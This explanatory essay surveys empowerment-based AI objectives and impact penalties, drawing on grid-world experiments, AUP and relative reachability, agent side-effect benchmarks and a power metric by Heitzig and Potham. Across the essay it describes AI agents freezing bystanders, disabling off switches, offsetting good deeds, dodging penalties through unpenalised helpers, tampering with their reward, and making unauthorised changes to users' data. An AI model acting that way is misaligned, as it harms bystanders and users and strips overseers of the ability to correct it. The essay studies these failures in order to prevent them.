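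Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this must happen. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander four more times than the random one does, and that each reduces the bystander's options by at least 0.5 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up worse off. The proof is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the assistant doesn't need a hostile goal to cause this harm, only to favour such actions often enough.

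For their experiments they built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people each earned a point for reaching a goal, and neither person's points depended on the other's. The assistant could not see the goals. Yang and colleagues trained it with four goal-agnostic objectives, which rewarded it for the user's empowerment or range of choices, and varied what it could do:

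| What the assistant could do | What happened in the example grid |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway, and never pulled it back |
| Push boxes only | It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | It still disempowered the bystander, though it could no longer stand in the way |
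| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more as training went on |

The bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives in all four settings. In the hallway, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The freezing is more worrying because the assistant gained from it. The user's empowerment rose the more the assistant froze the bystander, probably because the bystander could no longer block the user. Ben's coin had the same effect on Ann, and she too would have gained if someone had tied his hands.

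To check whether the people's goals were causing the conflict, the researchers tried 110 placements of the goals and the key needed to reach them in the first grid. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so the conflict depended more on the grid's layout than on the people's goals. In the other four, the assistant could not block the hallway with the box because the goal was there.

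Across a wider range of randomly generated grids, disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 per cent, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. These rates are a poor guide to how often disempowerment would occur in ordinary buildings, because the program that generated the grids always started the user where boxes could trap them. It also kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's route, so the assistant could make the bystander's position much worse.

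The estimate of empowerment is crude too. The person takes one action, everyone moves at random for the remaining steps, and the estimate records only where the person ends up, so it ignores anything that needs a plan. The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas a real bystander might move the box or complain.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, but they add the two people's individual empowerment instead of measuring the pair as a unit. They tried it in the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half, the bystander's empowerment rose to an average of 2.08 per cent above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, it was 0.59 per cent below that level,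 but the difference was not significant.

Across the 106 grids, the user reached significantly fewer goals with this remedy than with an assistant that served only them, while the bystander reached significantly more. This suggests that the original assistant had kept the bystander from things they wanted, and had not only lowered their score on a crude measure. In the one grid that the paper examines closely, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open. They also doubt that the remedy would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

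### Adding options up or protecting whoever has fewest

Adding people's options together also allows one person to lose everything. Suppose Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1, and their assistant can do one of two things, or nothing:

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Give Ann the use of Ben's room and car | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Install a lift that takes a corner of Ben's room | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

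If the lift is too expensive, an assistant that maximises the sum gives Ann the room and the car. Her options increase from 8 to 32, while Ben's fall from 2 to 1, which leaves him no choice. An assistant that protects the person with the fewest options would refuse to do this. But it would also refuse the lift, however much Ann gained, because Ben would lose a tenth of a bit.

Adding up people's options in bits gives more weight to people with few options than adding up the options themselves. Doubling someone's options adds 1 bit whether they had two or two thousand, so the assistant gets as much credit for giving two more options to Ben, who has two, as for giving eight more to Ann, who has eight. But the total guarantees no one a minimum number of options. Taking away someone's last alternative lowers it by 1 bit, the same as halving a billionaire's options.

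Protecting the lowest figure doesn't separate good plans from bad ones when nobody can help the worst-off person. If a third flatmate is in a coma with 0 bits, the lowest figure is 0 under every plan, so the lift and setting fire to the kitchen score the same. The assistant could break such ties by comparing the next lowest person, then the next. Other rules, between the two extremes, give people with few options extra weight but not absolute priority. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out requirements that such a rule should meet.

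All of these rules assume that a bit matters equally to everyone. A resident who types on 64 keys can send up to 6 bits with each keystroke, while a resident who has only two buttons can send up to 1 bit with each press. If the assistant has time to repair only one device, maximising the sum means repairing the keyboard, even if the other resident needs the buttons to call a nurse. The figures partly reflect how many actions each person's body and equipment allow, so maximising their sum can favour people who are already more able.

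The sum also grows with the number of agents counted. If AI systems count as agents, an assistant could raise the total by running a million copies of itself, each with a few options. Using an average would remove that incentive, but the assistant could raise the average by leaving out, or getting rid of, anyone with below-average options.

### Universal optionality

One proposal counts far more than people's options. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, Ryo's follow-up to the forum post on optionality, assumes that people may well build a maximiser. It argues that the least harmful goal for a maximiser would be the diversity of states in the universe, over the longest possible time. Ryo calls a central part of this "universal optionality". An AI would weigh every action by whether it opened more states than it closed, and would look after whole ecosystems because they keep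 producing new ones. People could choose as they liked, as long as they did not destroy meaningful choices of other people or of wildlife.

The proposal addresses a real gap, because an assistant that counts only people's options has no reason to protect a marsh until someone has a use for it. Like most laws, the proposal also rules out options that destroy other people's options, which would stop the assistant from giving Ann the use of Ben's room.

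The first difficulty is calculation. Listing every arrangement of ten objects was already impractical, and this proposal covers every state of everything, for all time. The essay gives a reason to think there is no shortcut. It argues that ecosystems need time to develop at their own pace because of *computational irreducibility*, the idea that the only way to find out how some processes turn out is to run them. But if nobody can predict what a marsh will produce, the AI cannot work out whether draining it would close more states than it opened. It would have to use a rough estimate, with the usual risks for a maximiser.

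The exclusion rule needs much interpretation too. If Ann takes the last seat on the bus, Ben cannot have it. If a farmer drains a marsh, the frogs lose their home and some future villagers gain a food supply. Almost every use of something scarce takes an option from somebody, so a strict version of the rule would forbid nearly everything. A looser version has to specify which lost options are serious, and the essay assigns AI systems to settle such conflicts.

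The essay suggests four layers of priorities, with earlier layers overriding later ones. Open-ended diversity comes first and the empowerment of others comes last. If the frogs, or some more exotic system, offered a greater variety of states than a village did, the AI would favour them over the villagers. In response to a related worry about a person who wants to live alone in the mountains, the essay argues that an AI could never be sure this was a mistake and so would leave the person some freedom. That protection depends on the AI's uncertainty, so it presumably weakens as the AI gets better at prediction.

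A reply published with the essay acknowledges that combining many agents' interests is still an unsolved problem. It also says that the best plan for every perfectly patient agent is to take control of the universe. This is Cannell's convergence, but it makes two people rivals, because they cannot both control the universe. The reply suggests empowering every agent in the world, weighted by the evidence that it is an agent. That gives a rough answer to which agents count, but it doesn't settle what happens when two of them want the same thing.

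Finally, much of the variety in the universe is of no use to anybody. The essay gives 0123456789 as an example of something more diverse than 1010101010, but 7302918564 contains the same ten digits and is no more informative. Giving weight to how different things are has the same problem that diversity measures had with the keystroke recorder. The essay also values *causal power*, the number of different kinds of change that a system can bring about, and a new disease could score well on both diversity and causal power. The exclusion rule would apply to a deadly disease, since it takes away its victims' options, but might not apply to a thousand different mild rashes that left everyone able to do whatever they could do before.

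### Would an AI that valued its own options protect other people's?

Some advocates of option-maximising objectives think an AI might not need to be told to care about anyone else. They argue that it cannot know what it will need in the distant future, so it should keep as many futures open as it can. Free people produce ideas and inventions that the AI would not have thought of, and coercing them closes off the futures those ideas would open. On this argument, even a selfish AI would leave people free.

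The lamp example shows the problem with this if "options" means empowerment. If an AI controls Ann's switch while Ben keeps tossing his coin, the AI has 0 bits of empowerment, but it can raise that to 1 by gluing Ben's switch down. The AI lacks control because Ben is unpredictable, which is the same trait that was supposed to make him valuable. A more capable AI might not need the glue, because it could watch Ben's switch and move after him, but Ben would still have no control over the lamp.

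Salge and Polani note that in simulations, a robot maximising its own empowerment avoids people whose behaviour it cannot predict, and that a better model of a person lets it keep more control near them. It would be drawn towards a person who could repair or recharge it. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe agents that could sense only how crowded each direction was. These agents evolved to form structures, staying near enough to others to have something to sense and far enough away to move. Their neighbours were useful as landmarks, and what those neighbours could do made no direct difference.

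An AI's strength relative to other agents also matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a simulation of two pendulums joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when one was stronger, it dominated the other. The same objective made a simulated flock of 125 agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Two pendulums are a very simple model of people and AI, but their behaviour is at least a warning, because people usually hope this argument will restrain an AI much more powerful than we are.

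The villain in the dungeon game shows most clearly how self-interest can lead an agent to keep someone alive without letting them go free. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the villain the ability to heal the player. It pushed the player into the lava and, when they were about to die, healed them just enough to keep them alive but never enough for them to get back to safety. It could control a living player, which added to its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the villain's own empowerment, it let the player die. The villain also scored points for reducing the player's options, so it was not purely selfish, but its self-interest was the reason it kept the player alive, and gave it no reason to let them escape.

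The argument is stronger for measures that reward variety instead of control. An AI with the same objective as the agent that opened its pet's fence might gain from our freedom, though it would gain just as much from random events such as dice rolls. For an AI whose objective rewards control, the argument works best when people supply something the AI needs and can supply it only if they are free. For example, engineers might have to move around a power station and use their own judgement to keep it running. The AI would then have a good reason to protect their freedom to do that work, until it could run the power station without them.

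## Penalising the loss of options instead of maximising them

An assistant that maximises someone's options may keep them in the hall, advise against every trip or freeze a bystander, because every extra option raises its score. A more cautious approach is to give the AI an ordinary task, such as fetching the post, and deduct an *impact penalty* from its reward when its actions change what the AI can still reach or achieve. The measure of options then only limits how the AI does its task.

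The aim is to prevent *side effects*, meaning damage that the designer did not think to forbid. If a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to go round a vase that stands in its way, and no designer can list everything in a flat that it should avoid breaking. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

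task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, such as how the flat would look if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The penalty should be large enough to stop the robot from walking into a vase to save a few seconds, but not so large that it won't break eggs to make an omelette.

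### Three penalties, and a box in the hall

Suppose the household robot earns 50 points for fetching the post and loses 1 for each step, and a heavy box stands in its way. The short route takes 5 steps, but the robot has to push the box into a corner, where nobody can ever get it out. The long route takes 7 steps, and the robot only pushes the box aside. Without a penalty for losing options, the short route scores 45 and the long one 43, so the robot takes the short route.

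The box could be in any of five places, and we can ignore where the robot is. A box in the corner can never reach the other four. After the long route, the robot is on the far side of the box and can still move it to four of the five places, though not back to where the box started.

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount β from the robot's reward if it makes the starting state unreachable. This does not help the robot choose between the two routes, because both make that state unreachable and so receive the same penalty. The penalty is also the same whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred.

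Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss over all states:

d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) × Σ over states *x* of max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline and *N* is the number of states. R(*s*; *x*) is γ^*k* if the robot needs *k* steps to get from *s* to *x*, and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, the penalty is 4/5 for pushing the box into the corner and 1/5 for pushing it aside. If we count the penalty once, the short route scores 45 − 0.8β and the long one 43 − 0.2β. The robot takes the long route to fetch the post when β is between 3.3 and 215.

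Because of the "max", making one state reachable does not make up for making another unreachable. A penalty for lost empowerment would not have this property. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a robot replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then broke, the robot's empowerment might not change.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, count goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the robot could collect under the *i*th function if it took action *a* now, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The reward under *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is

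R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Suppose the three auxiliary goals are to have the box by the window, to have it in the corner, and to have the robot at the door:

| Action | Window | Corner | Door | Total change | Change ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box into the corner | 0 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Push the box aside | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |

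The long route scores higher once λ is above 4. Three of the 11 points in the second row come from the robot getting better at a goal, since AUP penalises gains as well as losses.

Turner and colleagues protect the robot's ability to achieve random goals because they assume that designers will get the task slightly wrong and correct it later. A robot that can still achieve many arbitrary goals can probably also achieve the right one after the correction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models this as a game in which a person tells the AI its true goal only after a delay, so the AI does best by staying able to achieve a range of plausible goals.

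The third method also looks ahead to later tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that a broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it. When the robot finishes its present task, it gets a bonus of

β × Σ F(*i*) × γ^*Nᵢ*

where F(*i*) is the chance that its next task is *i*, and *Nᵢ* is the number of steps that task would take. If the five box positions are equally likely next tasks and γ is close to 1, the bonus is about 0.2β after the short route and 0.8β after the long one. The gap of 0.6β is the same as with relative reachability.

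In the full version, the robot imagines a second robot that has done nothing so far, and gets credit for a future task only once both would have finished it. The exponent becomes the larger of the two robots' step counts. The paper shows that, in a world without chance, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

### What the robot should compare with

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of penalty. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, an obvious choice, the robot is also penalised for changes that other people make. When the resident eats the last piece of sushi, every state with the sushi in it becomes unreachable, so the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

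The robot could instead compare the present with a world in which it had done nothing from the start. The resident would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the robot does not interfere. But suppose the robot earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so the robot is penalised at every step while the vase is intact. At 0.5 points a step with 15 steps to go, the penalty would total 7.5 points. The robot can avoid most of this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, gave the extreme example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, when he interviewed Turner in 2021.

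Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no further penalty to avoid. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tower, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The robot therefore needs *rollouts*, predictions of what would follow if it did nothing from then on.

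Without rollouts, the penalty can be far too small. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it idles for the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appears to change very little. With γ = 0.996 and staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being off.

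Even with rollouts, the one-step baseline has several faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door on its way to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to go back and close the door. AUP would even penalise it for closing the door, since that changes what it can achieve.

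Their other example is a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats makes nothing worse compared with that baseline. Following the road would be a better baseline, but only for driving.

The robot could also avoid the penalty by passing its work to a second machine. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this trick completely undermines every impact measure that uses the one-step baseline. If the household robot builds a helper that has the same task but no penalty, and then does nothing itself, it is always comparing inaction with inaction. Its penalty stays at 0 while the helper shoves boxes into corners. Rollouts weaken the trick by penalising the robot, when it builds the helper, for the damage it expects the helper to do, so their effectiveness depends on how well the robot predicts that damage.

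Under the baseline of doing nothing throughout, the comparison world has no helper. According to the essay, a helper then makes no difference to measures that do not refer to a particular agent. But AUP measures what this particular robot can achieve, so the helper could gather resources for the task while locking the robot in a cupboard whenever the robot's own abilities rose above the baseline.

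The vase and door examples show why no simple rule about undoing effects will work. Putting the vase back on the belt and closing the door both cancel something the robot did, yet we want only the second. When Filan raised the door example, Turner said he did not yet know a clean way to distinguish the two cases. Filan then suggested separating the wind from people whose choices the robot should respect, or the purpose of the task from the steps towards it. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the one-step baseline in a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, but in 2020 they recommended a baseline of doing nothing throughout because of cases like the door. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans also trace the main unsolved problems to basic design choices.

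Another such choice is whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses, which affects whether people can switch the robot off. If someone is about to press the switch, doing nothing would leave the robot unable to achieve anything. Blocking the switch leaves it with more abilities than this baseline, so a penalty on losses alone is 0. AUP counts the gain as a large change and penalises it. However, AUP also discourages welcome improvements, such as repairing the resident's jammed door.

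### Tests in small worlds

In their 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on simple grids. A program learned each task over 10,000 attempts, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. One grid had a dish of sushi moving towards a hungry person, another had the vase on the belt, and a third had a box that the program could push into a corner. The results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99 were:

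| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing throughout | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing for one step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference. The simple penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed the box test with every baseline.

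The table makes the one-step baseline look better than it is, because none of the three grids contained an open door or a helper. The researchers also tried eight values of β on each grid and kept the one with the best hidden score, which included safety. A designer could not choose β this way without knowing the side effects in advance.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on five grids, which contained, respectively, a crate, a pacing person, an off switch, a vase on a conveyor belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and produced the best outcome on all five. An agent using relative reachability disabled the off switch and put the vase back on the belt. This was the original version of relative reachability, which compares the agent's effects with doing nothing throughout and does not penalise gains in reachability. Turner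 and colleagues attribute both failures to these two design choices and expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests without them.

The successful version of AUP had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, for the same reason that the penalty was 1 instead of 250. But as few as five random goals were enough to protect the crate.

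These experiments also suggest a safer way to set λ, the weight on the penalty. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the program never finished the task. A designer could therefore start with a high λ and lower it until the program did something useful, without knowing which side effects to look for.

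In the 2020 experiments, a program with the future-task bonus but no baseline took the sushi in every episode, and one with the baseline never did. Both kept the box out of the corner. On the hardest grid, which had three boxes and three coins, a program with no bonus caused 3 side effects per episode. The exact calculation of the bonus ran out of memory there, but using a neural network to estimate it reduced side effects to 1.04 per episode. On the simple box grid, the program still caused 0.22 side effects per episode with the estimated bonus and none with the exact one.

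### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves through large, randomly generated patterns, and a single step can start a chain of changes that continues long after the agent has left. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the side-effect score is therefore an average over a series of steps after the episode ends. The first agents trained in SafeLife did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

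*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP to more complex worlds. Learning to achieve random goals defined over every detail of such a world would have taken an extreme amount of experience, so the researchers replaced the earlier 30 auxiliary goals with one. Turner told AXRP that this one goal, chosen without any information about the side effects, gave good results, and that the agent sometimes earned more task reward than an agent with no penalty. His explanation is that abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a dead agent, for example, cannot achieve any goal. That fits a world where disorder spreads, but a single goal gives less protection to something like a letter from the resident's daughter, which hardly any other goal depends on.

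### Side effects of current agents

AI agents now edit people's calendars, email and support tickets. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures *collateral damage*, meaning changes an agent makes during ordinary work that the user did not authorise. Of 2,211 runs with 11 leading models, 15.2 per cent caused such damage. Among runs that achieved their goal, the figure was 12.8 per cent, so checking only whether an agent finished its task would miss most of the damage.

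This benchmark did not test an impact penalty, and it defines damage by whether the agent had permission, not by whether options were lost. For example, an unauthorised change to a calendar counts as damage even if the owner can reverse it in seconds, but it would add almost nothing to a relative reachability penalty. To prevent such changes, a designer would have to list what the agent may edit, and impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

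*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests a less obvious side effect, in which reading something permanently removes an option. A link that works only once is an everyday example. Reading helps in some of the test worlds and hurts in others, and the benchmark compares each decision with the best possible one. In principle, an impact penalty covers this case without any change because it penalises the loss of an option whatever action caused it, but the agent has to predict the loss before it reads.

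Training can also target side effects directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) used examples of mistakes to teach small models about the effects of their tools. None of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when an unfamiliar task left this unclear.

A penalty with the same form as AUP has worked on current language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had five small models score each move in a text adventure, and penalised a larger model's moves by how far their scores differed from those of the most harmless move. At one setting, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. But the scores measured matters such as honesty and harm, so the result supports the form of the penalty more than it supports measuring options.

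### What a penalty changes for wireheading

Penalising the loss of options removes the worthless maxima that come from rewarding options. The keystroke recorder gave the resident a perfect empowerment score, but a robot gains nothing by connecting it under relative reachability, which ignores newly reachable states. AUP penalises the robot for connecting it if any auxiliary goal involves the disk. The future-task bonus needs its baseline to avoid the same problem, because without one a robot could raise its bonus by making more tasks possible, however pointless.

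A penalty for losing options still depends on which differences count. Suppose the robot keeps a log that it cannot erase, and its next entry will be one of two codes. With five places for the box, there are ten combinations of box and code. Writing either code rules out half of them, so relative reachability gives it a penalty of 0.5, compared with only 0.2 for pushing the box aside. Counting trivial differences made the robot hoard when it was maximising options, but now makes it too timid, which is probably the safer mistake.

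The penalty does much less to stop the robot tampering with its own reward, and may make tampering more attractive, because tampering is often a low-impact way of getting a high reward. For example, the robot earns 0.8 per step for cleaning and 1 with a photograph taped over its camera. Cleaning means moving chairs and emptying bins, so it might incur a penalty of 0.1 per step. The photograph disturbs almost nothing and peels off easily, so its penalty might be 0.02. The advantage of tampering would then grow from 0.2 to 0.28.

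The penalty can limit how far the robot goes to protect its photograph. Locking the resident out of the flat or taking control of the building's power supply would change a great deal, so either would incur a large penalty. This limit could matter a lot, because Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box would devote itself to its own survival.

Whether the penalty deters the robot from drugging the tea depends on whose abilities it covers. AUP protects what the robot can achieve, and sedating the resident may hardly affect that. Filan raised this concern about a broken vase, which matters because its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that a robot's abilities are much easier to specify than a person's, and that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. But a resident who no longer wants anything will not correct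 the robot, so the drug breaks the first condition. A penalty based on the resident's own options would catch a drug that left them unable to stand, but would miss one that only took away their will to act.

The penalty is also an estimate, so a robot may choose plans whose side effects its model underestimates. A maximiser makes a different kind of error, such as filling the flat with mirrors that it mistakes for doorways. With a penalty, a mistake can only make a harmful plan look harmless, and the robot has no reason to choose that plan unless it also helps with the task. If the model wrongly predicted that someone could pull the box out of the corner, the robot would take the short route to save two steps, but it would not look for other boxes.

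*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order: obeying people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and the task itself. Because the order is strict, no amount of task reward can outweigh the penalty for a side effect. But a system has to learn how to score each objective, and the paper accepts that the risk of reward hacking then depends on how accurate those learned scores are.

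### Turner's later doubts

By 2021 Turner still saw a use for impact penalties in robots that might break things, but he was less hopeful about using them to control very powerful AI, partly because of competition. A company that can get more work out of its AI by allowing it slightly more impact will be tempted to do so, and with many companies choosing separately, he expected someone to go too far. This makes it hazardous to lower λ until the robot becomes useful, because a rival can always lower it a little more.

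He also said that these methods do not address *inner alignment*, which is whether a trained system adopts the objective its designers trained it on. A penalty in the training reward shapes behaviour during training, but the system may not keep avoiding side effects afterwards. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader are a reason to take this problem seriously.

In 2024 he added that the original examples now seemed quaint. A robot built on a language model would be unlikely to smash vases to save time when asked to clean a room, though it might break them because it mispredicted the effects of its actions. He thought AUP might still be useful for making agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but that asking them to check might work just as well.

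The collateral damage in 2026 only partly supports this view. Current models understand requests far better than the agents in the grid worlds, but they overstepped their authority in about one run in seven. If they overstepped because they failed to foresee the effects, a penalty computed from the same poor predictions would not have stopped them. A penalty would be more likely to work if they foresaw the effects and went ahead anyway.

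## An objective based on the goals people are able to reach

Impact penalties mostly protect what a robot can achieve, and rely on people to correct it when it goes wrong. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, want AI systems to protect and increase what people can achieve. They proposed this in August 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later they derived a revised version from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

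Their robot estimates how well each person would do at each of many possible goals if that were the person's goal. It combines these estimates over goals, people, time and chance into one score, and favours actions that raise the score. They do not have the robot infer a person's actual goal, because they think people's goals change and that behaviour is not enough to identify them.

### The power of one person

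A goal here is a set of states, such as all those in which the resident is in the garden. A person's *capability* for a goal *g* is 1 in any state that satisfies it, and 0 if everything has ended without it. In all other states it is

C(*s*, *g*) = γₕ × E[ C(*s′*, *g*) ]

where *s′* is the next state and γₕ is the person's discount factor. Capability is therefore the chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. If the resident gets to the garden 80 per cent of the time, and it takes ten steps, their capability at γₕ = 0.99 is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.72.

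The average, E, depends on the robot's model of what this person would do if they wanted *g*. The model can include their mistakes, their habits and what they expect other people to do. Empowerment has no such model, because it takes a maximum over everything the person could do.

Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about capability. One is that capability is zero only when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The axioms narrow down the formula but do not fully determine it, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest version.

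The next layer adds up a person's capabilities to give their *individual power*, in bits:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Each part of the formula has a purpose:

- Because it is a sum, adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
- The logarithm makes power additive, so a person with two unrelated sets of choices has the total of their bits.
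- The exponent rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, would also have 1 bit if ζ were 1, but has 0 bits when ζ is 2.

In the three rooms from the comparison of measures, with ζ = 2, no discounting and the current state left out, the results are:

| Situation | Places | Chance of reaching each | Individual power, in bits |
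|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, four doors to four rooms | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Room B, four doors to two rooms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Room C, the faulty lift | 4 | 0.25 | −2 |
| The partly repaired lift | 4 | 0.7 | 0.97 |

The faulty lift scores below zero because four chances of 1/4, when squared, add to only 1/4. The 2026 axioms require every state, including the current one, to satisfy some goal. This adds at least 1 to the sum, so individual power is never negative. Room C then scores 0.32 bits.

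The encryption box does even worse than the lift. The person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting whichever future they want, so their individual power is −10 bits. Having the printed guide to the codes raises it to 10 bits.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. With *k* possible outcomes, complete control then gives log₂ *k* bits and pure chance gives −log₂ *k*. This symmetry is not evidence about how much people value reliability.

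### Combining several people

The robot combines individual powers into an aggregate, P:

P(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ(*s*))

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the objective penalises inequality. When ξ is 1, each person contributes one divided by their effective number of goals, so people with few goals dominate the sum.

If the robot does nothing, Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1, so the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 and P is 0.68. Giving Ann the use of Ben's room and car would leave her with 5 bits and Ben with 0. The sum would become 1/32 + 1 and P would fall to −0.04, so the robot refuses. It accepts the lift that takes a corner of Ben's room, because Ann would then have 8 bits and Ben 0.9, which raises P to 0.89. This formula does better than adding up the bits, which favoured the room-and-car plan over doing nothing, and better than protecting whoever had least, which ruled out the lift.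 It also works if a third flatmate is in a coma, because that adds 1 to the sum under every plan.

The rule evens out power rather than money. Suppose half the available money would give either flatmate 0.25 bits of power, but all of it would give one of them 1 bit. If both start with nothing, P is higher when one person gets everything (−0.58) than with an equal split (−0.75), so the robot gives all the money to one of them.

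Heitzig and Potham also want to protect a person's last choice. They prove that no gain to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers only one other person. If taking away Ben's last choice let two others each go from two goals to five, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so the robot would do it.

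ξ would have to be about 33 to protect him against eight billion other people. But the robot already refuses the lift when ξ is 2, because it gives so much weight to Ben's tenth of a bit. It is hard to see how one value of ξ could suit both a shared flat and a whole population.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of people. Two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, while one person with 1 bit gives P = 1. A robot that could influence who was on the list would therefore have a reason to prefer a smaller population. The death of someone already on the list would still count as a loss, because they would stay on it with almost no power. Heitzig and Potham expect large-scale uses to raise problems of population ethics, as theories of welfare do.

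### Time, chance and soft maximisation

The long-term score, L, covers everything from now on:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η P(*sₜ*)) )^ρ ]

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, η makes the robot prefer steady power to alternating highs and lows, and ρ makes it averse to uncertainty. Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and there is no discounting. Two steps with 2 bits each then score 1, while one step with 1 bit and another with 3 score 0.68. Similarly, a certain 2 bits in a single step is better than an even chance of 1 or 3 bits, which scores 1.68. Setting ρ to 1 also lets a computer calculate L one step at a time.

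Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ Q), where Q is the long-term score it expects after that action. When βᵣ is 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. Under this rule, called *soft maximisation*, the robot favours better actions but does not always take the best one.

Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss subtle but important aspects of power and the world model will contain errors. A full maximiser might push whatever the measure leaves out to an extreme. The value of βᵣ balances this risk against that of too often choosing actions that actually disempower people.

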